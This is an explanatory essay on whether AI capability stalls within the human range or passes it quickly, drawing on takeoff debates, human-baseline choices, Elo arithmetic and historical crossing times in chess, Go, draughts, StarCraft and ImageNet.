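# Whether AI Progress Stalls Near Human Level or Passes It Quickly

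## What it means to stall at human level or to pass it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep improving at tasks that people also do, such as playing chess, labelling photographs and writing software. On any one of these tasks, a system usually starts out worse than people and may end up better than all of them if it improves for long enough. Researchers disagree about how quickly AI will move through the range of human skill, if at all. Some expect this to happen so quickly that AI is hardly ever evenly matched with anyone. Others expect it to take decades, or expect AI to get stuck within that range.

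Suppose a program that beats good amateurs at a board game today will play the world champion in five months, on a date already fixed. Two views of AI progress suggest that a close match is unlikely, for different reasons. The AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, thought a nearly even fight improbable when the Go program AlphaGo met the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because the program's makers had picked the date in advance and would have needed exactly the right amount of progress by then. If he is right, the program in our example will probably have improved too little or too much for a close match. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, found that game programs had improved gradually over decades against better and better players. If that pattern holds, the program will hardly improve in five months and will lose.

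### Four paths through the human range

The human range on a task is the span of skill from a beginner to the best human alive. An improving system that enters this range could take any of four paths.

If AI progress plateaus at human level, it stops somewhere within the human range, and more effort and computing power no longer help much. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think this is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems working together, because developers can copy such systems, speed them up and enlarge their memory, which nobody can do with a brain. They are much less sure how far above human level diminishing returns would set in.

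In a slow passage, the system keeps improving but takes decades to cross the range of human performance. Chess programs, for example, took about 49 years to go from beginner level to a higher rating than any human's, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In a fast passage, the crossing takes months or a few years. Versions at every intermediate level still exist, but each is out of date soon after anyone has tested it.

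The last path is a jump, in which one release is clearly below the best people, the next is clearly above them, and nothing in between ever existed. Outsiders can easily mistake a fast passage for a jump. If a developer trains a system for half a year and publishes only the first and last versions, the public sees a jump, even though the developer may have recorded smooth progress between them.

That last case shows why speed and continuity are separate. The AI safety textbook of CeSIA, a French research centre, also distinguishes them. Chess players measure skill in Elo ratings, and AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating on record at 2,882. A program that gained three points every day would cross that range in under two years without ever making a sudden jump.

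Much of the literature discusses this as "takeoff", the passage of AI in general from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that the path will be continuous because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He calls this "slow takeoff", but as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, he means only that the world economy doubles once over four years before it first doubles in a single year, which would be extraordinarily fast by any historical standard. Even if progress is continuous, Davidson estimates in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* that there is about a 15% chance of takeoff in under one year and about a 60% chance of takeoff in under five. Arguments that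 progress will be smooth therefore don't show that it will be slow.

### Which humans?

The usual landmarks in the human range are the beginner, the median person, the trained expert and the best person alive. For chess, AI Impacts uses ratings of 800 for a beginner, 1,500 for an average player and 2,200 for a professional. These figures are approximate. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the beginner nearer 1,000, and the 1,500 average covers only people who play chess, which most people do not. The range also has no natural lower limit. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that on almost any task some people, at the extreme those in a coma, can do nothing at all, so it makes more sense to start from a beginner than from the worst human performance.

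Researchers use "human level" to mean very different levels of performance. One example is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that programs must sort into categories. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses two human levels. The lower one comes from five untrained people, whose median score was 81% correct, and the higher one from a practised annotator with an error rate of 5.1%. Programs passed the untrained people in 2012 and the annotator in 2015. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five labellers, relabelled the images so that one picture could have several correct answers, and found that only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. The year in which machines reached human level at this task could therefore be 2012, 2015 or 2020, depending on which people they are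 compared with and how answers are scored.

In radiology, too, whether a model counts as superhuman depends on which humans it is compared with. The essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia better than three of the four radiologists in its study. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so the model beats over 99% of humanity even though it did not beat all four radiologists.

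Researchers often compare AI systems with a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). The baseline can depend heavily on which group is tested. On the exam questions in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, got 34.5% right. The test's makers estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, though they acknowledged that this was partly guesswork. The gap can also be large among ordinary annotators. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to decide whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowd workers who called themselves experts in English scored 68.5%, those who did not scored 69.0%, and a group of local students scored 80.8%. An AI system that stalled at 75% on this task would be above human level if the baseline came from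 either group of crowd workers, but below it if the baseline came from the students.

The size and selection of the groups also vary. *VISTA* (2026) reports results on four benchmarks, whose human reference groups were 486 members of the general public, 106 people from an online recruitment service, 16 adults with university degrees, and a single novice out of two computer science students. The group of 486 is for the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes three figures: the fewest actions needed by anyone who already understands the game, the fewest that any first-time player took on each level, and the official baseline, which is an upper-median count among first-time players. The baseline excludes people who failed to finish a level, so it reflects somewhat better performance than an ordinary person's.

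Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-like ability, also depend on which humans are used for comparison. Genewein and colleagues use the median human on most cognitive tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the popular definition of AGI as matching or beating people on most tasks because it doesn't specify which people, so anyone claiming AGI can quietly choose a favourable comparison group.

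Two recent papers offer decent proposals for better comparisons between AI and people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI, then reporting what share of the sample the system beats. They prefer the 99th percentile to the top score as a mark of near-universal superiority, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to grade questions by the share of the whole world population that could answer them. With a base of ten, a question that only one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. They have no test results for the whole world, so they ask a language model to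 extrapolate from the groups they do have, and the resulting levels are estimates.

None of these baselines is enough to establish whether AI has passed the best person alive. Contests are more useful for that, and analyzing them requires different mathematics.

### From a skill gap to a win probability

An Elo rating is a number that a player earns through results against other rated players. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. Let *d* be the skill gap, the AI's rating minus the human's. The scale is built so that every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which makes the odds on the AI 10^(*d*/400) to 1. Odds of *x* to 1 are the same as a probability of *x*/(1 + *x*), and this gives the win probability *p* for a single game:

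p = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Skill gap *d* | 10^(−*d*/400) | Win probability *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

The table reverses for negative gaps, so an AI that trails by 200 points wins 24% of games. In games with draws, such as chess, *p* is the expected score, with a draw worth half a point.

The near-even range covers skill gaps of up to 200 points in either direction, within which each side wins at least about 24% of games. The range is 400 points wide, roughly a fifth of the distance from a chess beginner to the highest human rating on record.

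Suppose the good amateurs in the opening question are rated 1,800, the program 2,000 and the champion 2,800. The program beats the amateurs in about three games out of four, but it would win only about one game in a hundred against the champion. It has to gain between 600 and 1,000 points in five months to make the match close. Chess programs gained about 43 points a year on average over their 49 years, and at that pace it would gain 18. If it gained 1,500 instead, it would be 700 points ahead of the champion and win 98% of the games.

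Ratings and single matches can also give different dates for when machines passed humans. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but according to AI Impacts, the best machine rating didn't overtake the best human rating until 2006. Neither date is wrong, because a strong player can lose a short match to a slightly weaker one, and the machine ratings come from a separate list.

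### Prior, posterior and Bayes's rule

The formula needs a skill gap, and before a match nobody knows it. People have only guesses, some more probable than others. A prior is the set of probabilities that someone gives to rival hypotheses before seeing a result, and a posterior is the set they should hold afterwards. Bayes's rule leads from one to the other. For a hypothesis H and a result E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

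A hiker knows that it rains on 20% of days in a valley. Dark clouds appear at breakfast on 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. This morning the clouds are dark. Rainy days with dark clouds make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all days, and dry days with dark clouds make up 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Dark clouds therefore appear on 0.42 of all days, so the probability of rain rises from a prior of 20% to a posterior of 0.18/0.42, or about 43%.

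A hiker sees clouds that are three times as common on rainy days as on dry ones. Statisticians call this ratio the Bayes factor. If it were 1, the hiker would learn nothing about the chance of rain from seeing the clouds. Similarly, an AI result supports a slow passage past human level over a fast one only to the extent that the result would be more probable if the passage were slow.

### How much warning people get

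The speed of this passage matters beyond board games because it determines how long people have to respond between AI that equals them and AI that far exceeds them. In a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by its human authors, Sarma and colleagues ask whether further gains after human level will be "observable in time to respond". They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes or days. A takeoff lasting years would leave time to study the systems, develop safety measures and adapt laws, but in a fast one people would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared.

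Experts have long disagreed about how quickly AI would pass human level. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked researchers to assume that machines had reached roughly human level, then estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Among the most cited researchers in the sample, they were 5% and 50%. The survey predates today's language models and is better evidence of how much experts disagreed than of how quickly AI will pass human level.

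How much warning there is also depends on which levels of ability one measures between. Genewein and colleagues measure from the median person to a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, a far wider range than from a beginner to a champion. Grace considers a narrower range, from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. This range deserves particular attention because systems at its upper end could help build their own successors. Sarma and colleagues add that this could happen inside the laboratories before the systems have had much effect on the economy, in which case developers would see the change as it happened and most other people would learn of it afterwards.

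## The argument that human level is a small target

People who expect AI to pass human level quickly often begin with the size of the human range. If people occupy only a tiny part of the scale of possible skill, an improving system should move through that part in a short time. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Narrow range: the span from a human beginner to the best human is small compared with the range of possible skill.
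2. No special level: nothing in the way AI systems improve makes them slow down or stop at human level.
3. Fast progress: AI skill grows quickly compared with the width of the human range.

If all three hold, a system spends little time near human level, so at a random moment it will probably be well below or well above that level.

### The village idiot and Einstein

The picture behind the argument is older than today's AI systems. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky contrasted two scales of intelligence. The first, which he thinks fits everyday life, runs from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top. On the second, which he prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. He measures distance along this line by differences in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have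 a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks a few minor genetic differences may be all that separates them.

Yudkowsky drew a long stretch of empty line to the right of Einstein because he thinks the human brain is badly suited to science. He says it evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and that it needs its full power to multiply two three-digit numbers. His examples of what might lie further right, such as a computer the size of a planet, come from science fiction, and he concedes that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right, but neither man had a unit of measurement that could have settled the disagreement.

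Bostrom brought the comparison to a much larger audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of the book, the computer scientist Davis (2014) reports that Bostrom expects a human-level AI to become immensely more intelligent than people, probably within a few years and possibly within minutes. Bostrom summarized the argument in a talk quoted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, saying that "the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." In his account, AI reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and the village idiot after more still, then passes Ed Witten, a leading physicist, a few moments later.

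Yudkowsky made the general claim again in March 2016, while AlphaGo was playing Lee Sedol. He called human-equivalent competence "a small and undistinguished region in possibility-space", which covers the first two premises, that the region is small and that nothing marks it out. He added that AI will spend less time in that region if there has been more progress elsewhere in AI and if there is a larger "hardware overhang", meaning existing computing power that a new method can use at once. By his account, Go programs were about as good as the best humans for one week in late January. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he allowed that people may be able to find and exploit a strong program's flaws for longer than he had thought.

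Bostrom took the comparison between Einstein and the village idiot from Yudkowsky, so their agreement on it is not independent evidence.

### How narrow is the human range?

The human range can only be narrow compared with the range of skill below it or above it. AI Impacts looked at the skill below and concluded that the human range is wide by comparison. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These people were already good enough to work in a laboratory or enter the contest, so the whole population must vary even more. But AI Impacts did not look at how much skill is possible above the best people, and the premise that the human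 range is narrow depends on that just as much.

Chess, the game where the scale of skill is best understood, gives a rough idea of how much room there is above human level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the best chess program of 2024 a rating of 3,643. The highest human rating on record is about 2,080 points above a beginner's, and the best program is roughly 760 points above that. The human range therefore covers over 70% of the distance from a beginner to the best program. This figure is approximate because programs and people are rated on separate lists, and chess may offer less room at the top than science does.

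How wide the human range looks also depends on the scale. A contributor to *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes a 1960s study that counted how many trials different learners needed before they could pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. Subtracting these numbers, the contributor finds that the gap between monkeys and the slowest humans (710 trials) is about the same as the gap between the slowest and the best humans (622). But measured by ratio, the human range looks much wider than the gap below it, because the children learned about twice as fast as the monkeys and the best humans learned five and a half times as fast as the children. The study is also old, and its slowest humans were small children.

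The deeper problem, according to both AI Impacts and Davis, is that nobody has a good way to measure intelligence across species, let alone across species and machines. The relevant scale for forecasting AI is the effort needed to build a machine of a given ability. AI Impacts says this explicitly but has no unit for that effort. People who argue that the human range is narrow have mostly used brains as a substitute.

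### What similar brains can and cannot show

The argument from brains often starts by comparing humans with chimpanzees. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that only humans have been to the moon, even though both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra module for engineering. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but the main visible difference is that their brains are three or four times larger.

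Yudkowsky and Soares explain this by comparing intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, which has a threshold. In a lump of uranium, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction dies out if each split causes slightly less than one more on average, but grows explosively if it causes slightly more than one, so two nearly identical lumps can behave very differently. Intelligence may have crossed a similar threshold between apes and people, and AI may cross one too. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody knows where that threshold would be for AI, and say their wider case about the danger of AI does not depend on it passing human level quickly.

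Davis doubts that bigger brains reliably bring more power. He notes that brains grew far more in the long period before humans appeared than afterwards, but that this earlier growth produced nothing like human civilization. A machine might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but no comparable leap in achievement. Someone who believes in thresholds can accept all this, but must then explain why AI should meet another threshold just above the human level.

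The chimpanzee comparison also weakens the other half of the brain argument. Yudkowsky infers that Einstein and the village idiot are close in ability because their brains have the same parts. But chimpanzees share many of those parts with people, and on his own account the two species are far apart in ability. Since similar brains can differ greatly in ability, the similarity between two people's brains is weak evidence that their abilities are close.

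Grace (2015) raises a different objection in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look nearly identical, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may simply have a broken fuel tank. It already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, so an afternoon's repair will make it fast. Someone building a first car might look at the yard and expect high speed soon after the car can crawl, but that car may need two more centuries of engineering. Differences in intelligence between people could likewise come from faults rather than from differences in design. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them at a limited rate, so people would vary in intelligence however hard it is to design a better brain.

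A reader replied to Grace that computers might also become better copies of the same design quickly. She answered that the best AI at any time is by definition the best that anyone has built, and it would be strange for developers to have an excellent design and only broken copies of it. This seems right for mature systems but is less clear for a new method, whose first version may well contain errors that are easy to fix.

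Grace's objection removes one reason to think the human range is narrow, without giving any reason to think it is wide. Someone building a rocket car at home can't infer from another rocket car's slowness how long their own will take.

### What doubling a brain is worth

Grace has also worked out, very roughly, how much chess skill a bigger brain would bring. Her calculation has three steps:

- The standard deviation of human brain size, which measures how far people typically are from the average, is about 10% of the size of a brain. Seven increases of 10% come to nearly a doubling, so doubling a brain means going up about seven standard deviations.
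- Brain size has a correlation of about 1/3 with intelligence. Seven standard deviations of size therefore go with about two of intelligence.
- An estimate in the book *Genius in Chess*, which Grace calls unjustified, makes this worth about 300 Elo points. She finds the figure plausible. A standard deviation in chess skill is about 300 points, and if intelligence accounts for half of the variation, two standard deviations of intelligence are worth 2 × 300 × ½ = 300.

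Doubling a chess program's hardware, by contrast, adds only 30 to 60 points. At that rate, covering the 2,080 points from a beginner to the best human takes 35 to 69 doublings, compared with about seven at the brain's rate.

This comparison supports a fast passage through the human range. If future AI systems gain as much from extra hardware as brains seem to gain from extra size, they will cross that range in a fifth to a tenth as many hardware doublings as chess programs needed. Grace presents this as one way general AI could differ from game programs, but in the same article expects AI to cross the range slowly.

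But the calculation does not show that the human range is narrow. Almost everyone's brain size is within three standard deviations of the average, and the largest brain in that group is less than twice the size of the smallest. On Grace's figures, this difference is worth about 250 points, or an eighth of the distance from beginner to champion. Practice and other differences between people must account for the rest.

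It also gives absurd results for other species. A human brain is at most two doublings larger than a chimpanzee's, which would put the chimpanzee only 600 points behind a person, but chimpanzees cannot play chess at all. Even among people, a correlation does not establish what enlarging a brain would do. Grace rightly calls each of the correlations problematic but suggestive.

### Why people might differ so much

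The psychiatrist Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and used the history of Go to support it in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He then read Grace's evidence that programs had taken decades to get from mediocre to outstanding human performance in many fields. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he tried to explain how the human range could be so wide when human brains are so alike.

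He first considers Grace's suggestion of harmful mutations. He accepts that they could make people differ in intelligence, but thinks they don't solve his main puzzle, because he would still expect the gap between a mouse and an average person to be far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

His next idea is that brains did not evolve for tasks like chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a building game. She needs a calculator, so she makes one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second however fast the computer is. Most people may play chess in a similarly indirect way, while masters have found a way to use more of the brain's underlying power. A poor player would then be close to the worst possible, and a program could take decades to go from poor to excellent play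 even though neither level is far along the scale of general intelligence. Alexander sees driving as a problem for this idea, because it relies on exactly the abilities that brains evolved for, yet self-driving cars, as they looked to him in 2017, had still been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

Alexander drew another explanation from driving. A self-driving car may judge distances better than any person and handle icy roads worse than most, so its average falls within the human range even though hardly any of its individual abilities do. He was surprised that such averages fall within the human range so often. One of his readers answered persuasively that people only compare themselves with computers at tasks where both have a chance. Nobody pits a person against a computer at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters. If so, the record over-represents fields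 in which AI lingers near human level, and the human range is a smaller target than it appears from the record.

The last possibility is that Hofstadter was right. Alexander imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. At a steady pace, a project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee would need roughly another fifty to pass Einstein. The numbers are invented, but he offers some support from brain size. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while a chimpanzee's is 275 to 500. The range among the men was therefore 450, not much smaller than the gap of 550 between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee's. He compares people to whales, which account for most of the variation in size among animals because once they evolved a way to grow bigger, they kept getting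 bigger.

Alexander leans towards this last explanation, mainly because he can't think of a better one, and he draws two opposite lessons from it. AI progressing at a steady pace would take a long time to cross such a wide range. But evolution produced the whole range quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

### Ability and training

Most of these comparisons mix up what people are born with and what they have learned. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* gives the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who has practised for several hours a day since he was five. He would easily beat the essay's author, who hardly plays, but this reveals little about how their brains compare. The essay therefore distinguishes competence, which varies enormously, from the ability to learn, which it treats as much more similar between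 people.

The same confusion affects claims about the average person. *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* opens with a guess that Carlsen's lead over the median human at chess is 10 to 1,000 times the median human's lead over a "dumb" one. But if a beginner is rated 800 and an average player 1,500, Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 puts him only about twice as far above the average player as that player is above the beginner. The guessed ratio is much larger only because the median human has never studied chess and so is little better than a beginner. Another contributor to the discussion notes that the median human couldn't write a thousand years ago, and that this changed because of schools rather than better brains.

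It is less clear that people are alike in their ability to learn. One contributor to the same discussion cites the psychologist David Wechsler, who found in 1935 that the best of a thousand people are often only two or three times as good as the worst at abilities with a natural zero, such as running. But *Critique of Paper* disputes a study's claim that students learn at remarkably similar rates, pointing out that the study's fast learners (the 75th percentile) learned about twice as fast as its slow ones (the 25th). If the logarithm of learning speed followed a bell curve, that twofold gap would imply about a twentyfold gap between the extremes of a thousand people. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) also attributes low skill to slow learning, but it relies mainly on its author's own struggles with one kind of manual and spatial task.

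An AI system can reach human level in competence while remaining below it in learning efficiency. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* estimates that AlphaGo needed a hundred million games to become as good as Lee Sedol, who has played about 50,000 in his life. By that count, AlphaGo learned about 2,000 times less efficiently than he did.

A reader of Grace's article on slow traversal explained why this matters for forecasts. Suppose a language model trained on general text gets extra training in British history and then answers history questions far better. The improvement reflects the extra training and is little evidence of the model's general ability. Similarly, the gap between a chess beginner and a champion may come mostly from chess training. If so, the decades that programs took to cross it are a poor guide to how long AI will take to cross the human range in general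 intelligence. This objection seriously weakens the evidence for a wide range, but it doesn't establish that the range of general intelligence is narrow, because nobody has measured that range on a scale that also fits machines.

### Whether anything stops AI at human level

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that AI will not stop improving at a task once it equals the most capable human. The paper calls this version of the second premise the "no human ceiling" assumption and gives three reasons for it.

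First, AI has already passed the best people at several tasks. Besides chess, the paper lists Go, the Japanese board game shogi, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and predicting the shapes of proteins. In chess, the rating difference gives the best program of 2024 an expected score of 98.8% against the strongest human player in history. Second, AI systems are becoming more general, so the paper expects them to surpass people at more and more tasks. Third, DeepMind's researchers looked for a principled argument that progress should end at the level of the best humans and did not find one. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal" and accept that such an argument may exist.

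The strongest evidence here is the superhuman systems that already exist. They prove that no general law limits machines to human level. According to the paper, many of them also work quite differently from people, which makes it less likely that human limits apply to them. But most of the examples are games with fixed rules and a clear winner. Extending the result to law, management or research relies on the trend towards general systems, and a general system could still be superhuman at some tasks and stuck at others.

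Bostrom also gives a physical reason. In a talk transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, he observes that a brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can be as big as a warehouse or bigger. Davis gives little weight to added speed, because a slower machine can do everything that one ten times as fast can do, given ten times as long. That is true in principle, but in practice a machine that needs ten years for a one-year project would struggle to compete with the faster one.

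Davis also suggests why progress might slow within the human range. Researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the mental processes everybody shares, because minds like his are rare. This matters most if developers build AI by understanding human thought and copying it. The main objection to the second premise today is that current systems learn largely from what people have written and done, which may keep them close to the level of those people.

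Even if the "no human ceiling" assumption is correct, AI could pass human level slowly. The paper also assumes that AI capability will not make large, sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow smoothly.

### Why a narrow range is not enough

The time a system spends in the human range is the width of the range divided by the speed of progress:

time in range = width of range / speed of progress

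This formula does not include the amount of possible skill above people. Suppose that skill at some game runs from 0 to a million points and that people again cover 2,080 of them. The human range is then a small target, about 0.2% of the scale. At the average pace of chess programs, 43 points a year, a program would still take 48 years to cross that range, which is slow even though it is a tiny fraction of the 23,000 years the whole scale would take.

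AI could also pass through the human range quickly even if that range is wide. The program in the earlier example, which gains three points a day, would still cross the human range in under two years if that range took up nearly the whole scale and the scale ended just above the best human. A narrow range is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a short passage. The argument depends on the third premise, and that premise helps only if we measure width and speed in the same units. Yudkowsky's distance between brain designs doesn't meet this condition, because nobody knows how much of that distance AI developers cover in a year. Davis made much the same point in 2014. He agreed that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a man and a mouse, but denied that we can infer from this alone which gap AI will take longer to cross.

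The case that AI will pass human level quickly has to rest on what drives its progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Evolution took millions of years to make our ancestors' brains three or four times larger, whereas the language model GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as its predecessor, GPT-2. The paper also argues that AI could speed up its own development by automating research.

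To estimate how quickly a system would cross the human range, we need to know both how fast computing power grows and how much skill the system gains with each doubling. Grace's two rates of gain lead to very different estimates. If computing power doubled twice a year, a system that gained 300 Elo points per doubling would go from beginner to champion level in about three and a half years. One that gained 30 to 60 points, as chess programs do, would take between 17 and 35 years.

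## How long AI has taken to cross the human range

The estimates of 3.5 years and of 17 to 35 years describe an imaginary system. The research group AI Impacts has estimated how long real systems took to cross the human range on several tasks. For each task, it chooses one level of human performance near the bottom of the range and another near the top, looks for the first AI system to reach each, and counts the years in between. The result depends on which levels it chooses, and the evidence about early programs is often thin.

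### Four games and a photograph test

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range, from 1957 to 2006. The start date relies on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who put a machine at about 800 Elo points in 1957 without giving a source. The first complete chess program dates from about the same year, so programs seem to have played like human beginners almost as soon as they could play. The end date relies on the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rated the program Rybka at 2,902 in 2006, above the human record at the time, Kasparov's 2,851.

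Chess programs kept improving at much the same speed after they passed the best human players. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558, a gain of 656 points in 14 years. That is 47 points a year, compared with 43 a year within the human range.

Go players rank themselves from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 9 dan for the strongest professionals. Early programs had no ranks because they seldom played in human tournaments, but according to informed guesses by the Go programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki, they were above beginner level by 1987. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017 as the end date, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, so AI took over 30 years to cross the human range.

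Winning a three-game match doesn't prove that AlphaGo was stronger than Ke Jie, so Grace also looks at a later version, which won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat him. This is a lead of about 363 Elo points. The later version would therefore be stronger than Ke Jie even if the earlier one were almost 363 points weaker than him and won only slightly more than 11% of its games against him.

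For draughts (checkers), AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) counts from 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his program on television. The program could easily beat novices, though it is unclear how early it became that good, and the latest plausible date is 1961. The count ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook became champion without winning a game in the match, so it had only roughly equalled the best human. Draughts programs therefore took about 38 years, or at least 33, to cross the human range.

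The evidence is weakest for StarCraft, a fast computer war game. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) counts from 1998, when the game came out. Programmers told him that even then somebody could have written a program able to beat a person who had recently learned to play. He stops counting in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional known as MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's world circuit. Korzekwa labels this level "superhuman" in one table, but in the text he more accurately describes it as a high professional level.

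Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it controlled the game faster and more precisely than any human could, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly agrees. DeepMind later limited the program to 22 actions in five seconds and made it move the camera around the map as people do. Under those limits it outperformed 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, so one player in 500 may still have been better. The twenty years from 1998 to 2018 therefore cover most of the human range in StarCraft, but not the top.

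ImageNet is the exception among the five because the crossing took only three years. Programs get five guesses at what each photograph shows, and an error means all five were wrong. AI Impacts counts from 2012, when a program called AlexNet reached an error rate of 15.3% and passed the untrained people, to 2015, when another program reached 4.5% and passed the practised annotator.

Hardly anybody practises labelling photographs, so a talented and well-trained person might do much better than that annotator. If we move the upper landmark to the best of Shankar's five labellers, whom programs matched only in 2020, the crossing takes eight years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts, counts from about twice the human error rate in 2013 to half of it in 2017, which gives four years. All of these times are far shorter than those for games, but a few hours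 of practice at labelling photographs also span a much smaller range of skill than a lifetime of chess.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* also gives a figure of 18 years for limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The count runs from Loki, which played better than the average person in 1997, to Cepheus, which was effectively unbeatable in 2015. But being unbeatable is harder than beating the best people, and Polaris, a program from 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals. Ending the count with Polaris would reduce it to about ten years.

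### Counting from the professional level

People whose jobs depend on a skill may care more about AI's progress after it reaches the professional level than about its progress from the beginner level. In chess, the professional level is a rating of about 2,200. AI Impacts doesn't say when programs reached it, but at their average pace of 43 points a year, they needed about 16 years to get from 2,200 to Rybka's 2,902. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows the best programs for home computers, which went from 1,631 points in 1984 to above human level by 2005, or about 58 points a year. At that pace, going from 2,200 to 2,902 takes 12 years. By either estimate, programs spent most of the 49 years below the professional level.

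The difference is larger in Go. In October 2015, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional without a handicap, and it beat Ke Jie only 19 months later. One reason may be that the top Go ranks seem to be closer together than the lower ones.

*Jeopardy!* looks similar. According to AI Impacts, AI took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best player in 2011. AI Impacts guesses that a beginner is at least four times as far from the top as that weaker champion, so the full crossing would take at least a decade. But it bases this multiple on other games, so the result isn't independent evidence that crossings are slow.

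Draughts doesn't fit the pattern. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM advertised as one of the country's foremost players, but who was a strong local player and won the Connecticut championship four years later. AI took another 32 years to get from his level to Tinsley's, so starting the count at Nealey shortens it by only about six years. StarCraft has no interval to count, because AI first beat professionals in AlphaStar's 2018 matches and nobody has shown that AlphaStar went on to surpass the best of them.

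The times for chess and Go are long largely because AI Impacts measures from beginner level. Someone who accepts all of its dates could still expect AI to go from the level of an ordinary professional to that of the best in the world within a few years, as it did in Go.

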